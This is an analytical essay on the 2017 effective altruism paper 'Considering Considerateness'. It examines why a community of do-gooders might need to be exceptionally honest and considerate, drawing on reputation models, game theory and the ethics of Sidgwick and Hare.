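# "Considering Considerateness": the case that communities of do-gooders should be exceptionally honest and considerate

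## What the paper claims and what it means by considerateness

In *Considering Considerateness: Why communities of do-gooders should be exceptionally considerate*, Stefan Schubert, Ben Garfinkel and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people who work as a community to do good should take unusual care over how they treat others. All three worked on the research team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded in 2012 to build and support the effective altruism community. The Centre published the paper on its blog on 31 May 2017, and Schubert announced it the same day on the online forum where effective altruists discuss their work.

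Effective altruism is both an idea and a movement. In the slides for a talk, *Effective altruism, dynamic effects, and coordination*, Schubert (2016) described its goal as doing the most good, and also used MacAskill's more precise definition, promoting welfare using evidence and reason. Schubert added that the project is compatible with a range of ethical theories. An effective altruist with money to give asks which charity would achieve the most with it, and is prepared to switch causes if the evidence favours another. Some choose their careers in the same way.

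Many effective altruists are nevertheless consequentialists, who believe that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. For a consequentialist, a lie is wrong only when it leads to a worse result than the truth would have. Schubert gave this as one reason for writing the paper, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules*. Consequentialists see no intrinsic reason to follow a social norm (a shared expectation about conduct), so they might conclude that they should break norms fairly often. His example was a fundraiser who might exaggerate to raise more money for a good cause. The extra donations are obvious to the fundraiser, but the loss of trust in the community is out of sight and hard to measure.

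The paper's argument is therefore made on consequentialist terms, and someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself doesn't need it. Schubert also acknowledged that consequentialists had long made the general point that norms matter more than they seem to. He and his co-authors added that one person's conduct affects the reputation of everyone else in the group and how much its members trust one another.

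### How strong the claim is

"Considering Considerateness" states its thesis more strongly in some places than in others. The subtitle has the boldest version. In the summary, the authors write that considerateness "should be a surprisingly high priority" for communities of people trying to do good, and then, more tentatively, that "it could be" that such people should be "considerably more considerate than common sense morality requires". Common-sense morality here means the everyday rules of decent conduct that most people accept, such as keeping promises and not lying.

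"Considering Considerateness" asserts that communities of do-gooders should make considerateness a priority, but only suggests that they should be more considerate than common sense requires. The first claim can be true without the second, since a brusque and unreliable person might have every reason to prioritize considerateness and still need only to reach ordinary decency. The second claim is stronger because it implies that people who already meet the ordinary standard may need to exceed it.

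"Surprisingly" also needs a reference point. "Considering Considerateness" says that being friendly or reliable normally does only a little good directly, so its importance will surprise anyone who counts only that direct good. The conclusion, which the donor-advice site Giving Compass excerpts, describes the work as an initial stab at the questions. It accepts that considerateness has costs and that in some circumstances people should not be considerate. The paper is therefore making a claim about how much weight to give considerateness, rather than proposing a rule without exceptions.

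### The definition and the conduct it covers

The same excerpts define a considerate person as someone whose dealings and communications with other people are "notably guided by how they would like to be treated".

The definition covers dealings between people, so it excludes the choice of which charity to fund, however much that choice matters to the people the charity helps. The word "notably" makes considerateness a matter of degree, so a considerate person gives real weight to other people's wishes but can sometimes act against them. The definition sets no condition on motive. Someone who answers letters promptly out of affection and someone who does it to protect a reputation both qualify, as long as their correspondents' wishes guide what they do.

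The summary gives friendliness and reliability as examples of considerateness. Schubert gave a longer list in an interview recorded some months after the paper appeared, with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He named honesty as a key kind of considerateness, then loyalty, friendliness and respect. He thought that epistemic norms, which concern how people form and report their beliefs, might be especially important. The failing he most wanted to see less of was the temptation to overstate a project's impact, or play down the uncertainty about it, to attract donations. He also favoured a culture in which people help one another, though he doubted that the most productive people should grant every request.

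Readers of the forum post found a further ambiguity. One commenter imagined considerate people becoming so reluctant to bother busy colleagues that only the inconsiderate asked for help, and called this failing "meekness". Another replied that keeping quiet is often not the considerate choice, since many people would like the chance to help, particularly if the request is presented as an opportunity rather than a demand. That reply follows the definition closely, because considerateness depends on how the busy colleague would actually like to be treated, which a shy person may misjudge.

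### The trouble with the title

Schubert came to doubt the title, and perhaps to regret it. He told Wiblin that the authors had endless discussions about what to call the paper, and that readers then took it for a claim about niceness. He said the authors had meant that people should follow norms.

The misreading appears in the interview itself (Wiblin and Harris), where Wiblin introduces the paper with the wrong subtitle, as an account of why do-gooders should be "especially nice". A little later he sums up the argument as a call to be extremely honest and very nice to one another, and Schubert agrees that this is the claim. The correction came only when Wiblin asked whether a considerate community might stop telling its members that their projects were failing. The word "nice" has persisted since. In 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination among people with shared aims,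 the first piece of practical advice is to adopt "nice norms" to a greater degree.

Schubert's correction does not quite fit the published definition either, because that definition doesn't mention norms. If a colleague hates the telephone, a considerate person writes instead, although no general norm requires it. A clerk who turns away a late applicant follows the office's norm but disappoints the applicant. Norms and wishes overlap heavily, because most people want others to keep promises and tell them the truth. When a norm is known, people also don't have to find out what each stranger prefers. But norms and wishes still differ, most clearly over honesty.

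### Three readings and one donor

Suppose a charity used to estimate that it saves a life for every $3,000 it spends, but new data put the cost at $6,000. A loyal donor has often told the staff how much the old figure pleases her. She asks the fundraiser how things are going, and would rather hear $3,000 again.

If considerateness meant pleasing people, the considerate fundraiser would repeat the old figure. The falsehood would please the donor and serve the charity's immediate interest in keeping her money, and a fundraiser looking for an excuse could call it kindness. Schubert used almost the same case to explain why consequentialists needed the argument. "Considering Considerateness" was written to discourage this conduct, so it cannot mean pleasing people by considerateness.

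If considerateness means following norms, the fundraiser says $6,000, because the norm against lying applies whatever the donor's mood. That answer is clear and other people can predict it, but it is only as good as the norm. Where fundraisers commonly quote old and flattering figures, and donors half expect it, following the local custom would permit the $3,000 figure. Wiblin asked Schubert whether people should follow the norms that exist or the ones that ought to exist. Schubert answered that effective altruists should work out their own norms on questions of special importance to them, above all those about evidence and truth, and might demand more evidence than other people do. For everyday matters far from their mission, Schubert said, it is easier to go along with the mainstream.

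That answer also explains how the comparison with common sense can hold. If being considerate only meant obeying the ordinary norms, it would be hard to see how anyone could be more considerate than those norms require, except by obeying them more faithfully. Stricter norms about honesty allow a higher standard. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, an essay on the effective altruists' forum, lists norms against overconfidence and fallacious reasoning alongside the norm against lying. A fundraiser who accepted all of these would give the donor the $6,000 figure and tell her how uncertain it is.

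A commenter suggested the remaining reading to Schubert, which is that people's long-term interests are what matter. On this view, a painful truth can be the considerate thing to say. Learning the real cost may upset a donor for an afternoon, but if she wants to save lives, she is better off knowing it, because she can then move her money to a charity that saves more of them.

But this depends on what the donor wants, and donors want different things. In Clearer Thinking's *EA Efficacy and Community Norms* (2021), a podcast interview, Schubert said that donors rank effectiveness among their top criteria in surveys, and he rejected the cynical view that they don't care about it. Other preferences often outweigh it, though. When he and his colleagues told people that one charity was more effective than another, some still gave to the less effective one because it worked on disaster relief or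 spent less on administration. Those donors may still object to false figures, since a person can prefer disaster relief and want the facts about it. But an appeal to interests is weaker for some donors than for others. If a man gives mainly for the warm feeling and never learns the truth, an inflated number may not harm him. The appeal is also weak because the fundraiser decides where the donor's interests lie, and a fundraiser who believes in the cause will find it easy to think that the donor will eventually be glad to have supported it.

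The paper's definition is ambiguous in this case. "How they would like to be treated" may refer to the wishes people have now, or to the wishes they would have if they knew the relevant facts. If present wishes count, the considerate thing to do is lie and give the donor the cheering figure. If informed wishes count, the fundraiser has to ask what the donor would want if she knew that the old figure was wrong and that the staff knew it. Hardly anyone who gives in order to help would choose to be deceived about that. So honesty follows from the definition only if informed wishes count, and the word "would" allows that reading but doesn't require it.

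Respecting people's informed preferences does not always mean telling them everything. A donor may understand that cost estimates rise and fall, and still ask the charity not to give her the numbers. Respecting that request means not mentioning the cost, but it does not permit the fundraiser to tell her that the cost is $3,000.

The authors can also argue for honesty without relying on their definition of considerateness. If deception damages the trust on which a whole community relies, that is a reason to tell the donor the truth, whatever she would like to hear. When Wiblin contrasted niceness with honesty, Schubert's view was that honesty should take priority to quite a large extent.

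### Two philosophical accounts

Philosophers have written little about considerateness. Kristjánsson (2023), in *Considerateness Differentiated*, searched Google Scholar and found only two philosophical articles mainly about it, one of which was ostensibly about tact. The other, by Edna Ullmann-Margalit, is a useful contrast to the effective altruists' paper.

In *Considerateness*, Ullmann-Margalit (2011) describes a considerate act as one that aims to contribute to someone else's wellbeing with little sacrifice to oneself. For example, a stranger holds a shop door so that it does not slam in the next person's face, or a daughter tidies the kitchen because she sees that her parent is tired. Ullmann-Margalit sees considerateness as both the minimum that people owe one another in public, out of respect for their common humanity, and the foundation of a good family.

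Ullmann-Margalit's account aims at wellbeing where Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt appeal to wishes, so it fits better with the reading about long-term interests. The larger difference is that she defines considerate acts as ones that demand little of the person doing them, and "Considering Considerateness" does not. Telling the donor the truth may lose the charity a large gift, and it is doubtful whether so large a sacrifice would count as considerate in her sense. It would be honest, and perhaps admirable, but not much like holding a door. A community that was "exceptionally considerate" in her sense would do many more small kindnesses, while following the 2017 paper may require real sacrifices.

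Kristjánsson doubts that "considerateness" refers to a single thing. He treats it as a cluster concept, like "game", whose members resemble one another without all sharing any one feature, and he finds three virtues in it. The first is agreeableness, which helps people get along. In his example, a passenger in an airport security queue asks to go ahead because her plane is about to leave, and he lets her through. He needs no particular feeling towards her to do this, and what counts as decent depends on local expectations about queues. The second is an intellectual virtue, the practical wisdom to notice what matters morally in a situation and weigh it properly. The third is a moral virtue in the full Aristotelian sense, which lies between two extremes and is motivated by an emotion of its own.

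These do not exactly match the three readings of the paper, but they help explain why its title caused trouble. Readers who took "considerate" to mean "agreeable" would expect advice about being pleasant. Kristjánsson mentions a South Korean survey of more than 2,500 adults in which 55.4 percent chose considerateness as the most important virtue for a better society and 7.6 percent chose honesty. Translation may make the comparison less exact, but the survey offered the two as separate answers, whereas Schubert wanted one word to cover both. Aristotle called excessive agreeableness flattery. Kristjánsson finds that a strained description of anything that could go wrong in the airport queue, but it fits the fundraiser who says $3,000 very well.

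The full moral virtue is furthest from the 2017 paper, whose definition leaves out feelings. By that definition, a fundraiser who gives the donor the true figure only for fear of exposure can be as considerate as one who does it out of goodwill, so long as the donor's informed wishes guide what he tells her. Schubert did later write about character, in "Virtues for real-world utilitarians", a 2023 chapter with the psychologist Lucius Caviola that the Institute for Futures Studies' profile *Stefan Schubert* lists among his selected works.

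## Why belonging to a community raises the stakes

The fundraiser who lies to the donor about the cost of saving a life may bring in a larger gift. A consequentialist who advises against the lie has to find a bigger loss somewhere else. Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt look for it among the indirect effects, meaning what an act does later, through reputation or through the habits of a group. Their argument runs as follows:

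1. The direct effects of being considerate are usually small.
2. The indirect effects can be large.
3. People easily overlook the indirect effects, because they are out of sight and hard to measure.
4. The indirect effects are larger for someone who acts as a member of a community doing important work.
5. So members of such a community should be more considerate than they would otherwise have reason to be.

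Most of this is in the summary of *Considering Considerateness*. The explanation of why people overlook the indirect effects comes from Schubert's interview with Wiblin and Harris.

The conclusion compares a member of a community with the same person working alone. "Considering Considerateness" goes further and says members should be "more considerate than common-sense morality requires", which follows only if common-sense morality makes too little allowance for membership. That isn't obvious, because nearly everyone belongs to a family, trade or workplace whose reputation they can damage, and everyday rules of decency may already reflect this. For the stronger claim to hold, a community of do-gooders must differ from these groups in some way that calls for extra considerateness.

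### The four indirect effects

80,000 Hours sorts the indirect effects by where they occur and by whether they concern reputation or social capital (the trust and cooperative habits that help people work together).

| | Reputation | Social capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the community** | What other members think of the person who acts | How readily members trust and help one another |
| **Outside the community** | What outsiders think of the community | How readily people in society at large trust and help one another |

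If a researcher promises comments on a colleague's draft and never sends them, her reputation inside the community will suffer, and her colleagues will be slower to read her own drafts.

If several researchers do the same, people stop asking for comments, and even those who always kept their promises lose useful readers. The community loses social capital. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* uses the analogy of a shared water supply, where a little rubbish from one household makes no noticeable difference, but rubbish from every household ruins the water. It also describes dishonesty as contagious. Newcomers adapt to the level of honesty they find, so communities end up mostly honest or mostly dishonest.

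"Considering Considerateness" uses GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, as its example of how members' conduct can affect a community's reputation. GiveWell's two founding staff members promoted it on blogs and email forums without revealing that they worked there, and were found out. The essay argues that the episode could have hurt other effective altruists as well as GiveWell.

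The effect on society's social capital is the most speculative. A fraudulent appeal might make people warier of every charity, including those with no connection to the fraud. In the extracts on Giving Compass, Schubert and his co-authors suggest only that a community's visible acts may sometimes have an outsized effect of this kind. Effective altruists have tended to dismiss the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, but one reader of the forum announcement suggested that if trust and goodwill across society are so valuable, the foundation might produce them at a reasonable price. Without an estimate of the effect's size, it is hard to say why it should count in favour of considerateness but not Make-A-Wish.

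According to 80,000 Hours, a self-interested person would care only about the top left box, their own reputation inside the community. The researcher who breaks her promise suffers when colleagues think less of her, but other people bear nearly all of the remaining harm. She also works in the less trusting community, but in a group of 400 she bears only about 1/400 of that harm.

If an altruist's conduct costs a colleague with the same goal a donation, she has to count the whole loss, because it sets back her own goal. This is the main way a community of do-gooders might differ from a trade or a workplace, though it differs less clearly from a family, whose members also care how the others fare. 80,000 Hours adds that people normally hold do-gooders to higher standards and become suspicious when someone who claims to be socially motivated is often dishonest or unkind.

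### Why reputation restrains even selfish people

The effect on a person's own reputation matters even to someone who isn't altruistic. 80,000 Hours explains this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two bank robbers sit in separate cells. If both keep silent, they go free and split $1 million. If only one informs, the informer keeps the whole million and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five years. Each robber does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and go to prison, even though they would have gone free with the money if both had kept silent.

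Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the incentives. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which researchers submitted programs that played the game against one another over many rounds. The highest scorer was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It could at best tie with any single opponent, but it did well with every cooperative program and stopped cooperating with the others after they had exploited it once. In another version, Axelrod let successful programs multiply, and groups of cooperative programs became more common. He advised players to cooperate first, return both cooperation and defection, ignore whether the other player is doing better, and be easy to understand.

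Each program in the tournaments knew only how its opponent had treated it. In a close community people also talk, so someone who cheats one colleague may lose the cooperation of many. 80,000 Hours infers that people have even more reason to cooperate in real life, but admits that it is hard to know how well the tournaments model real life.

The comparison with tit for tat works better for reliability than for honesty, because tit for tat can punish a defection only if someone notices it. Defections between programs are always detected, and a colleague always notices when promised comments don't arrive, but a donor may never learn that a figure was false. A selfish fundraiser who is confident of getting away with a lie therefore has little reason to fear retaliation.

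Axelrod's tournaments support the claim that indirect effects can be large, at least for conduct that others can observe. They don't show that the effects grow when a person shares a reputation with others, because each program played only for itself.

### Does the cost grow with the number of members?

Wiblin argued in the interview that if one member of a ten-person movement exaggerates to win donations, someone's trust in ten people falls a little (Wiblin and Harris). In a movement of 100, the same exaggeration reduces trust in 100 people, so the total loss of trust is ten times as large, while the extra donations stay the same. Schubert agreed that this was broadly the argument.

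As an invented example, suppose a lie brings in $10,000 for a good cause and has a 5 percent chance of coming to light, in which case every member of the community loses $500 in donations. The expected cost is $25 per member. In a community of 100 that totals $2,500, and a consequentialist who counted nothing else would tell the lie. At 400 members the expected cost reaches $10,000 and cancels the gain. At 1,000 members it is $25,000, two and a half times the gain.

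The weak point is the assumption that each member still loses $500 however large the community becomes. One liar in a group of ten is a tenth of what outsiders know about the group. One liar among 10,000 may hardly change their opinion of the rest. So suppose that the loss per member falls as the group grows, starting from $500 for a person working alone:

| If the lie comes to light, each member's loss | Expected total cost, 100 members | Expected total cost, 10,000 members | The lie stops paying at |
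|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $500 | $2,500 | $250,000 | 400 members |
| Shrinks with the square root of group size | $250 | $2,500 | 160,000 members |
| Shrinks in proportion to group size | $25 | $25 | No size |

In general, if each of *N* members loses $500/*N*^*a*, the expected total loss is $25 × *N*^(1−*a*). In Wiblin's version, *a* is 0. When *a* is 1, the expected total stays at $25 however many members there are, because each new member makes everyone's share of the loss smaller, and the argument from size fails completely.

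The threshold also depends on the community size at which each member's loss is $500. If each member loses $500 in a community of 100, and the loss then shrinks with the square root of size, the lie stops being worthwhile at 1,600 members rather than 160,000. The chance of discovery may also rise with size, since a well-known movement attracts journalists and critics. In Wiblin's version, raising that chance from 5 to 10 percent would halve the threshold to 200 members.

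The guide from 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin was director of research at the time of the interview, takes a different view of ordinary cases. A controversial act affects 100 people's reputations in a community of 100 and 1,000 in a community of 1,000, but one person is also a smaller part of the larger community. The guide concludes that these two effects roughly cancel out in most cases. It makes an exception for viral publicity, especially bad publicity. If a member commits a murder that makes the news, the community suffers badly almost regardless of its size, because people remember a vivid story whether or not it is representative.

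If this qualification is right, Wiblin's multiplication holds for scandals, such as a fundraising lie that reaches the newspapers, but not for a curt email or a missed deadline. That is a serious limit, because most of what "considerateness" covers is small lapses like these. Membership could still make such lapses more harmful, since they can damage trust among colleagues and a lone worker has no colleagues, but the harm wouldn't keep growing as more members joined.

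### When outsiders judge a member by the group

All of this assumes that outsiders hold one member's conduct against the others. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) shows that they have reason to when they know something, but not enough, about an individual's record. If they could see everything a person had done, they would not need the group's reputation to judge that person. If they could see none of it, members would gain nothing by behaving well and would have no incentive to keep up the group's good name.

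In Tirole's model, an employer repeatedly meets agents she doesn't know. She can offer an agent an important task, which gives her the best outcome if the agent is honest and the worst if the agent cheats, or a lesser task with less at risk. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. The employer sometimes learns that an agent has cheated before, but often she doesn't, so an agent with a clean record may be honest or may have cheated without her finding out.

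Let *h* be the share of the group who behave honestly, and *u* the chance that a cheat's past has gone unnoticed. The probability that someone with a clean record will behave honestly is then

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*u*).

If half of all cheats go unnoticed, a person with a clean record is about 95 percent likely to be honest in a group where 90 percent behave honestly, but only about 67 percent likely in a group where half do. If every cheat were noticed, a clean record would make that figure 100 percent in both groups, and the person's group would no longer matter.

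Two groups made up of the same kinds of people can settle into opposite habits, because opportunists respond to whether their group is trusted. In a trusted group, people with clean records get the important tasks, so opportunists stay honest as long as the gain from cheating is smaller than the later loss of those tasks, allowing for the chance of exposure and how much they value the future. In a distrusted group, even people with clean records get the lesser tasks, so opportunists have no important tasks to lose and they cheat, which justifies the distrust.

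In the fundraiser's case, the harm to other members depends on how much donors already know about them. A donor who has followed a charity for ten years can rely on that experience, but one who knows only that a new project is run by effective altruists will rely on what they have heard about effective altruists. A scandal should therefore hurt new and little-known projects most, and a charity that publishes figures donors can check has some protection from the misconduct of others. The harm also depends on donors knowing that the liar belongs to the group. That is one reason 80,000 Hours advises members to be more reluctant to take on controversial projects in the name of effective altruism than when acting only as individuals.

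Tirole's theory gives less support to the argument from size. He treats a group's reputation as reflecting its members' average past behaviour, and one lie among 1,000 people moves that average a tenth as far as one lie among 100. But ten times as many people suffer from it, so the total harm is about the same, as 80,000 Hours supposed. The exception is a group that outsiders only just trust, because the employer in Tirole's model stops offering important tasks once her confidence falls below a certain point. A group close to that point could lose a great deal if one more member cheats.

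### A good name is easier to lose than to regain

In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), published about ten weeks before the paper on considerateness, Schubert and Garfinkel gave a further reason for caution. Dyeing a white cloth black is much easier than turning it white again, and they thought a reputation for integrity was plausibly similar. A movement can give up its reputation whenever it decides that keeping it is too burdensome, but it can't get it back just by changing its mind. Keeping the reputation leaves both options open, which is valuable for people who don't yet know what opportunities they will have. Schubert and Garfinkel also admitted that it is very hard to assess how reversible a decision to give it up would be, and treated this uncertainty as another reason not to rush.

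The result of the invented example depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. Suppose the $500 loss is $50 a year for ten years. If donors forgave the community after one year, each member would lose only $50, and the lie would yield a net gain in communities of up to 4,000 members instead of 400.

Tirole showed how distrust can outlast the people who caused it. He supposed that for one period the gains from cheating are so large that every opportunist cheats. Afterwards these people have stained records and less to lose, so they keep cheating. Employers can't tell newcomers from the earlier cheats, so they distrust everyone. If that suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers gain too little from honesty and start to cheat too. A one-period crackdown fails to restore trust. But Tirole offered this as an example, not a general result, and in the journal version of *A Theory of Collective Reputations*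 (1996) he derived conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation. Because the distrust in his example begins when a whole generation of opportunists cheats at once, the example is a better warning about a bad habit that spreads through a community than about one exaggerated figure.

If reputations are easier to destroy than to build, avoiding serious lapses matters more than small kindnesses. Many prompt replies may not make up for one fraud. This supports the case for exceptional honesty more than the case for exceptional friendliness.

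Schubert and Garfinkel connected the danger to the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any single member can in effect decide for a whole group. The more members a group has, the more likely one of them will act, whether or not the others think it wise. They compared three hard-to-reverse decisions: becoming political, growing large and giving up norms such as honesty. They thought the last was probably the most exposed to the curse, since one small group can ruin a reputation that everyone shares.

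Suppose each member independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a scandal. The chance of at least one scandal is about 10 percent among ten members and 63 percent among 100. In the larger group, one member who resolves never to cause a scandal lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point. To reduce it much further, that member has to influence what the other 99 do. Schubert and Garfinkel therefore pointed to a proposal by the philosophers who named the curse, that members agree on a code of conduct that makes anyone unlikely to act against the group's wishes.

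## When the norms are costly or conflict

A shared code of conduct would not settle every case, because its norms would sometimes conflict and following them would sometimes not be worth the sacrifice. Someone who asks for advice on a weak project may want both encouragement and the truth. A researcher who writes every reference people request has less time for research. And a consequentialist who is honest because honesty has good effects may one day face a situation where lying seems to have better effects.

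### Telling people that their project is failing

People sometimes ask Wiblin how to improve a project that he thinks they should abandon. He raised this when he and Harris interviewed Schubert, who largely put honesty ahead of niceness. Schubert added that an adviser who hides a low opinion of a project is being slightly dishonest, even without lying.

Earlier in the interview, Schubert had given a reason why frankness matters so much to altruists. A company whose products nobody buys goes bankrupt, but an ineffective charity can carry on for years because its failure is much harder to see. Colleagues therefore have to say when a project is failing. Schubert worried that effective altruists were too slow to close old projects.

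Advisers can still deliver an unwelcome verdict kindly. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* (Emily Tench, 2017) recommends careful phrasing and offers of help. These remove some of the conflict between honesty and kindness, but an adviser can phrase a verdict so gently that the listener misses it. Advisers may also be wrong, which is a reason to explain their opinion and say how confident they are.

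### How much help is enough?

Schubert gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has little time to spare. Considerateness might suggest that Bostrom should write letters of recommendation for everyone who asks, but Schubert thought this would probably be a poor use of Bostrom's time. He didn't want to call a refusal inconsiderate, because Bostrom would just be weighing the considerations accurately. Wiblin pointed out that this reasoning could give people more licence to be rude the more effective they are. Schubert agreed that it could go wrong, and said he wasn't recommending rudeness.

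The exemption is easy to abuse because people decide for themselves whether they qualify. Tench cites a survey in which 93 percent of American drivers rated themselves more skilful than the median driver. If researchers judge their own importance the same way, nearly all of them will feel entitled to turn people away. Refusing a letter is also inconsiderate by the paper's definition, since the applicant would like to have one. It seems better to admit this and then argue that the refusal is justified. Otherwise a breach of a norm stops counting as a breach whenever it has good results. An exemption based on scarce time also doesn't excuse rudeness, since a polite refusal takes only a minute.

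Much useful help takes little time. 80,000 Hours recommends "five minute favours", such as introducing two people or suggesting something to read. Tench describes Adam Rifkin, a technology entrepreneur who received more and more requests as he became successful. Rifkin pledged to make three introductions a day, which limited the demands on him while still helping many people.

The forum reader who worried about "meekness", when considerate people never ask busy colleagues for help, also proposed that people ask once or twice and make it easy to refuse, and that those they ask reply politely and be honest about how much they can do. If a community made this a habit, its members would have to guess less about who minds being bothered.

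Some people take help and never give any. Tench would discourage them by publicly rewarding those who are exceptionally helpful. 80,000 Hours goes further and advises members to withhold help from people who repeatedly fail to cooperate. It cites the psychologist Adam Grant's finding that the most successful people in many organisations are "givers", who help without keeping count, but that some givers do badly because "takers" exploit them.

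Two players who both use tit for tat can become locked in retaliation after a single defection. "Tit for two tats" avoids this by allowing a second chance, but it is easier to exploit. A second chance seems sensible in a community where most people mean well, since a colleague who misses a deadline may have been ill. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, warns that conformity and fear of confrontation can also push people into cooperating too much. He thinks there can be good reason to stop cooperating when the other side is aggressive or when accommodating them has become harmful.

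### Gossip, and niceness as a weapon

Members can withhold help from people who repeatedly let others down only if they know who those people are, and they mostly find out by talking. Yet one reader of *Considering Considerateness* proposed a norm against talking about people behind their backs, because it feels bad, makes the next meeting awkward and makes the listener think less of the speaker. Another reader quoted a research paper on groups that use negative gossip to control uncooperative members, who often comply because they fear for their reputations. Someone replied that this would justify gossip only as a sanction, and that better sanctions probably exist.

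A complete ban on criticising people in their absence is hard to reconcile with the paper's own argument, because concern for reputation can't restrain anyone unless people share what they know. But rumours can harm the innocent as easily as the guilty, and someone who never hears an accusation can't correct it. A first-hand warning to someone about to rely on an unreliable colleague is much easier to defend than general complaint.

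Another reader of *Considering Considerateness* warned of "weaponised requests for niceness". Some people attack others fiercely over small mistakes in the name of kindness, or threaten to leave the community unless they get their way on a minor issue. The paper's definition is vulnerable to this because it asks members to be guided by how others would like to be treated, and the most demanding people have the most wishes. The reader suggested checking whether the critic is willing to talk, while accepting that people who complain badly may still have a point. This check is imperfect, since a person may have good reasons not to talk to a colleague who has treated them very badly. It seems safer to look at the evidence for a complaint separately from how someone makes it.

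### Which norms to strengthen

No community can raise every standard at once. Outside matters of evidence and truth, Schubert preferred ordinary norms because inventing new ones and persuading people to follow them takes a lot of work. Wiblin added that outsiders will judge the community by ordinary norms anyway.

Tench chose four norms, after compiling a long list from two online forums, discussing it with other effective altruists and running a poll.

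| Norm | Why people fall short | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | They are overconfident | Confident people often gain status |
| Collaborative discussion | They defend themselves and miss flaws in their own arguments | The effort of not trying to win |
| Honesty | They underestimate the later harm of deception | More criticism, and sometimes hurt feelings |
| Assisting others | Their own work is easier to see and brings more credit | Time, money and exploitation by free-riders |

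The first three fit Schubert's category of evidence and truth fairly well. Tench left out acting considerately and not insulting people because she thought most people already do this quite well in daily life. The omission is odd given that the paper's title calls for exceptional considerateness, but it fits Schubert's later explanation that he had not meant niceness.

Tench's standard of honesty is stricter than the usual one because it also forbids "paltering", which means deceiving people with true statements. Her example is President Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended, so his present-tense statement was true. A fundraiser palters if he tells a donor that last year's report put the cost of saving a life at $3,000 but doesn't mention that the new figure is $6,000. Tench compares effective altruists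 to scientists, whom people expect to volunteer the evidence against their own theories.

Stricter honesty can look strange to outsiders. A commenter on a related forum post gave the example of telling a friend "I'll be there for you whatever happens". Almost nobody means this literally, since most people would report a friend who turned out to be a serial killer. But someone who promised support only up to a calculated limit would seem cold, and people would trust them less. The post's author replied that the usual promise is honest if the speaker means what the friend will understand by it. On that view, honesty depends on what listeners come to believe, which is also why Clinton's sentence doesn't count as honest.

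### The lie that nobody will discover

The whole consequentialist case for honesty faces a harder problem. If lying is wrong only because of its effects, it seems to become right when nobody will find out or when the gain is large enough. Schubert accepted that breaking a norm can sometimes bring very large benefits.

In the previous section's invented example, a lie that raised $10,000 and had a 5 percent chance of discovery had an expected cost of $25,000 in a community of 1,000. If the chance of discovery is only 0.1 percent, the expected cost falls to $500, which is less than the lie raises. If the chance stays at 5 percent but the lie raises $1 million, it raises more than its expected cost in any community of fewer than 40,000 members.

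The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick confronted this problem as a utilitarian, a consequentialist who judges outcomes by the happiness in them. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he first set aside cases that only refine a rule. A voter who gives a false answer about a secret ballot can want all voters to do the same, because general distrust of such answers helps to keep the ballot secret. A fundraiser who lies about costs can't want this of all fundraisers, because his lie works only while such lies are rare enough for donors to believe what fundraisers tell them.

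Sidgwick did not think this alone made an act wrong. One traveller may cross a bridge that would collapse under an army, and people may choose celibacy even though humanity would die out if everyone did. Society can safely approve of celibacy because the desire to marry doesn't depend on a belief that celibacy is wrong. But the aversion to lying does depend on a moral belief, and would fade if everyone agreed that people could lie when they liked. Sidgwick concluded that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie that he wouldn't want others in his position to tell, because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently.

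That conclusion strengthens the argument for honesty more among effective altruists than in society at large. Many of them are consequentialists who read the same essays, so a fundraiser who finds a clever argument for a secret lie should expect colleagues to find it too. If many of them act on it, a scandal becomes much more likely. But a fundraiser with an opportunity that none of his colleagues will have can still claim an exception.

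Sidgwick thought that, in society as it actually was, secrecy could occasionally make an act right, though a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that it did. He noted that concealment protects wrongdoers from disapproval and usually damages their habit of telling the truth. He also concluded that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about the idea that secrecy can justify an act. The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned this view as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the outlook of colonial rulers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialism does seem to imply that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly.

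Even if they are right, donors can read the same philosophy, and have reason to be wary of a fundraiser whose honesty depends on a calculation. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a forum post from 2022, illustrates this with two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Neither would ever kill a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most patients would presumably prefer Andrew, since Bob might misjudge the risk, or might correctly see that in one case there was none.

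### Keeping the calculation out of daily life

Richard Hare, an Oxford philosopher, offered consequentialists a way to avoid calculating the consequences of every act. His lecture *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978), about situations in which duties seem to clash, used a distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles, such as not stealing. At the critical level, they work out which principles to have, or what to do when the principles give no clear answer. He later imagined an "archangel" with no human weaknesses who thinks only critically, and a "prole" who can only follow principles. Real people need both kinds of thinking, though according to *Philosophers*, a reference site that quotes Hare's descriptions, they are not very good at the critical kind.

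Suppose the fundraiser wants the $10,000 and persuades himself that the chance of discovery is 1 percent when it is really 5 percent. In a community of 1,000, he will expect the lie to cost $5,000 and will tell it, though the true expected cost is $25,000. He would have avoided the mistake if, at a calmer moment, he had adopted a firm rule against lying to donors.

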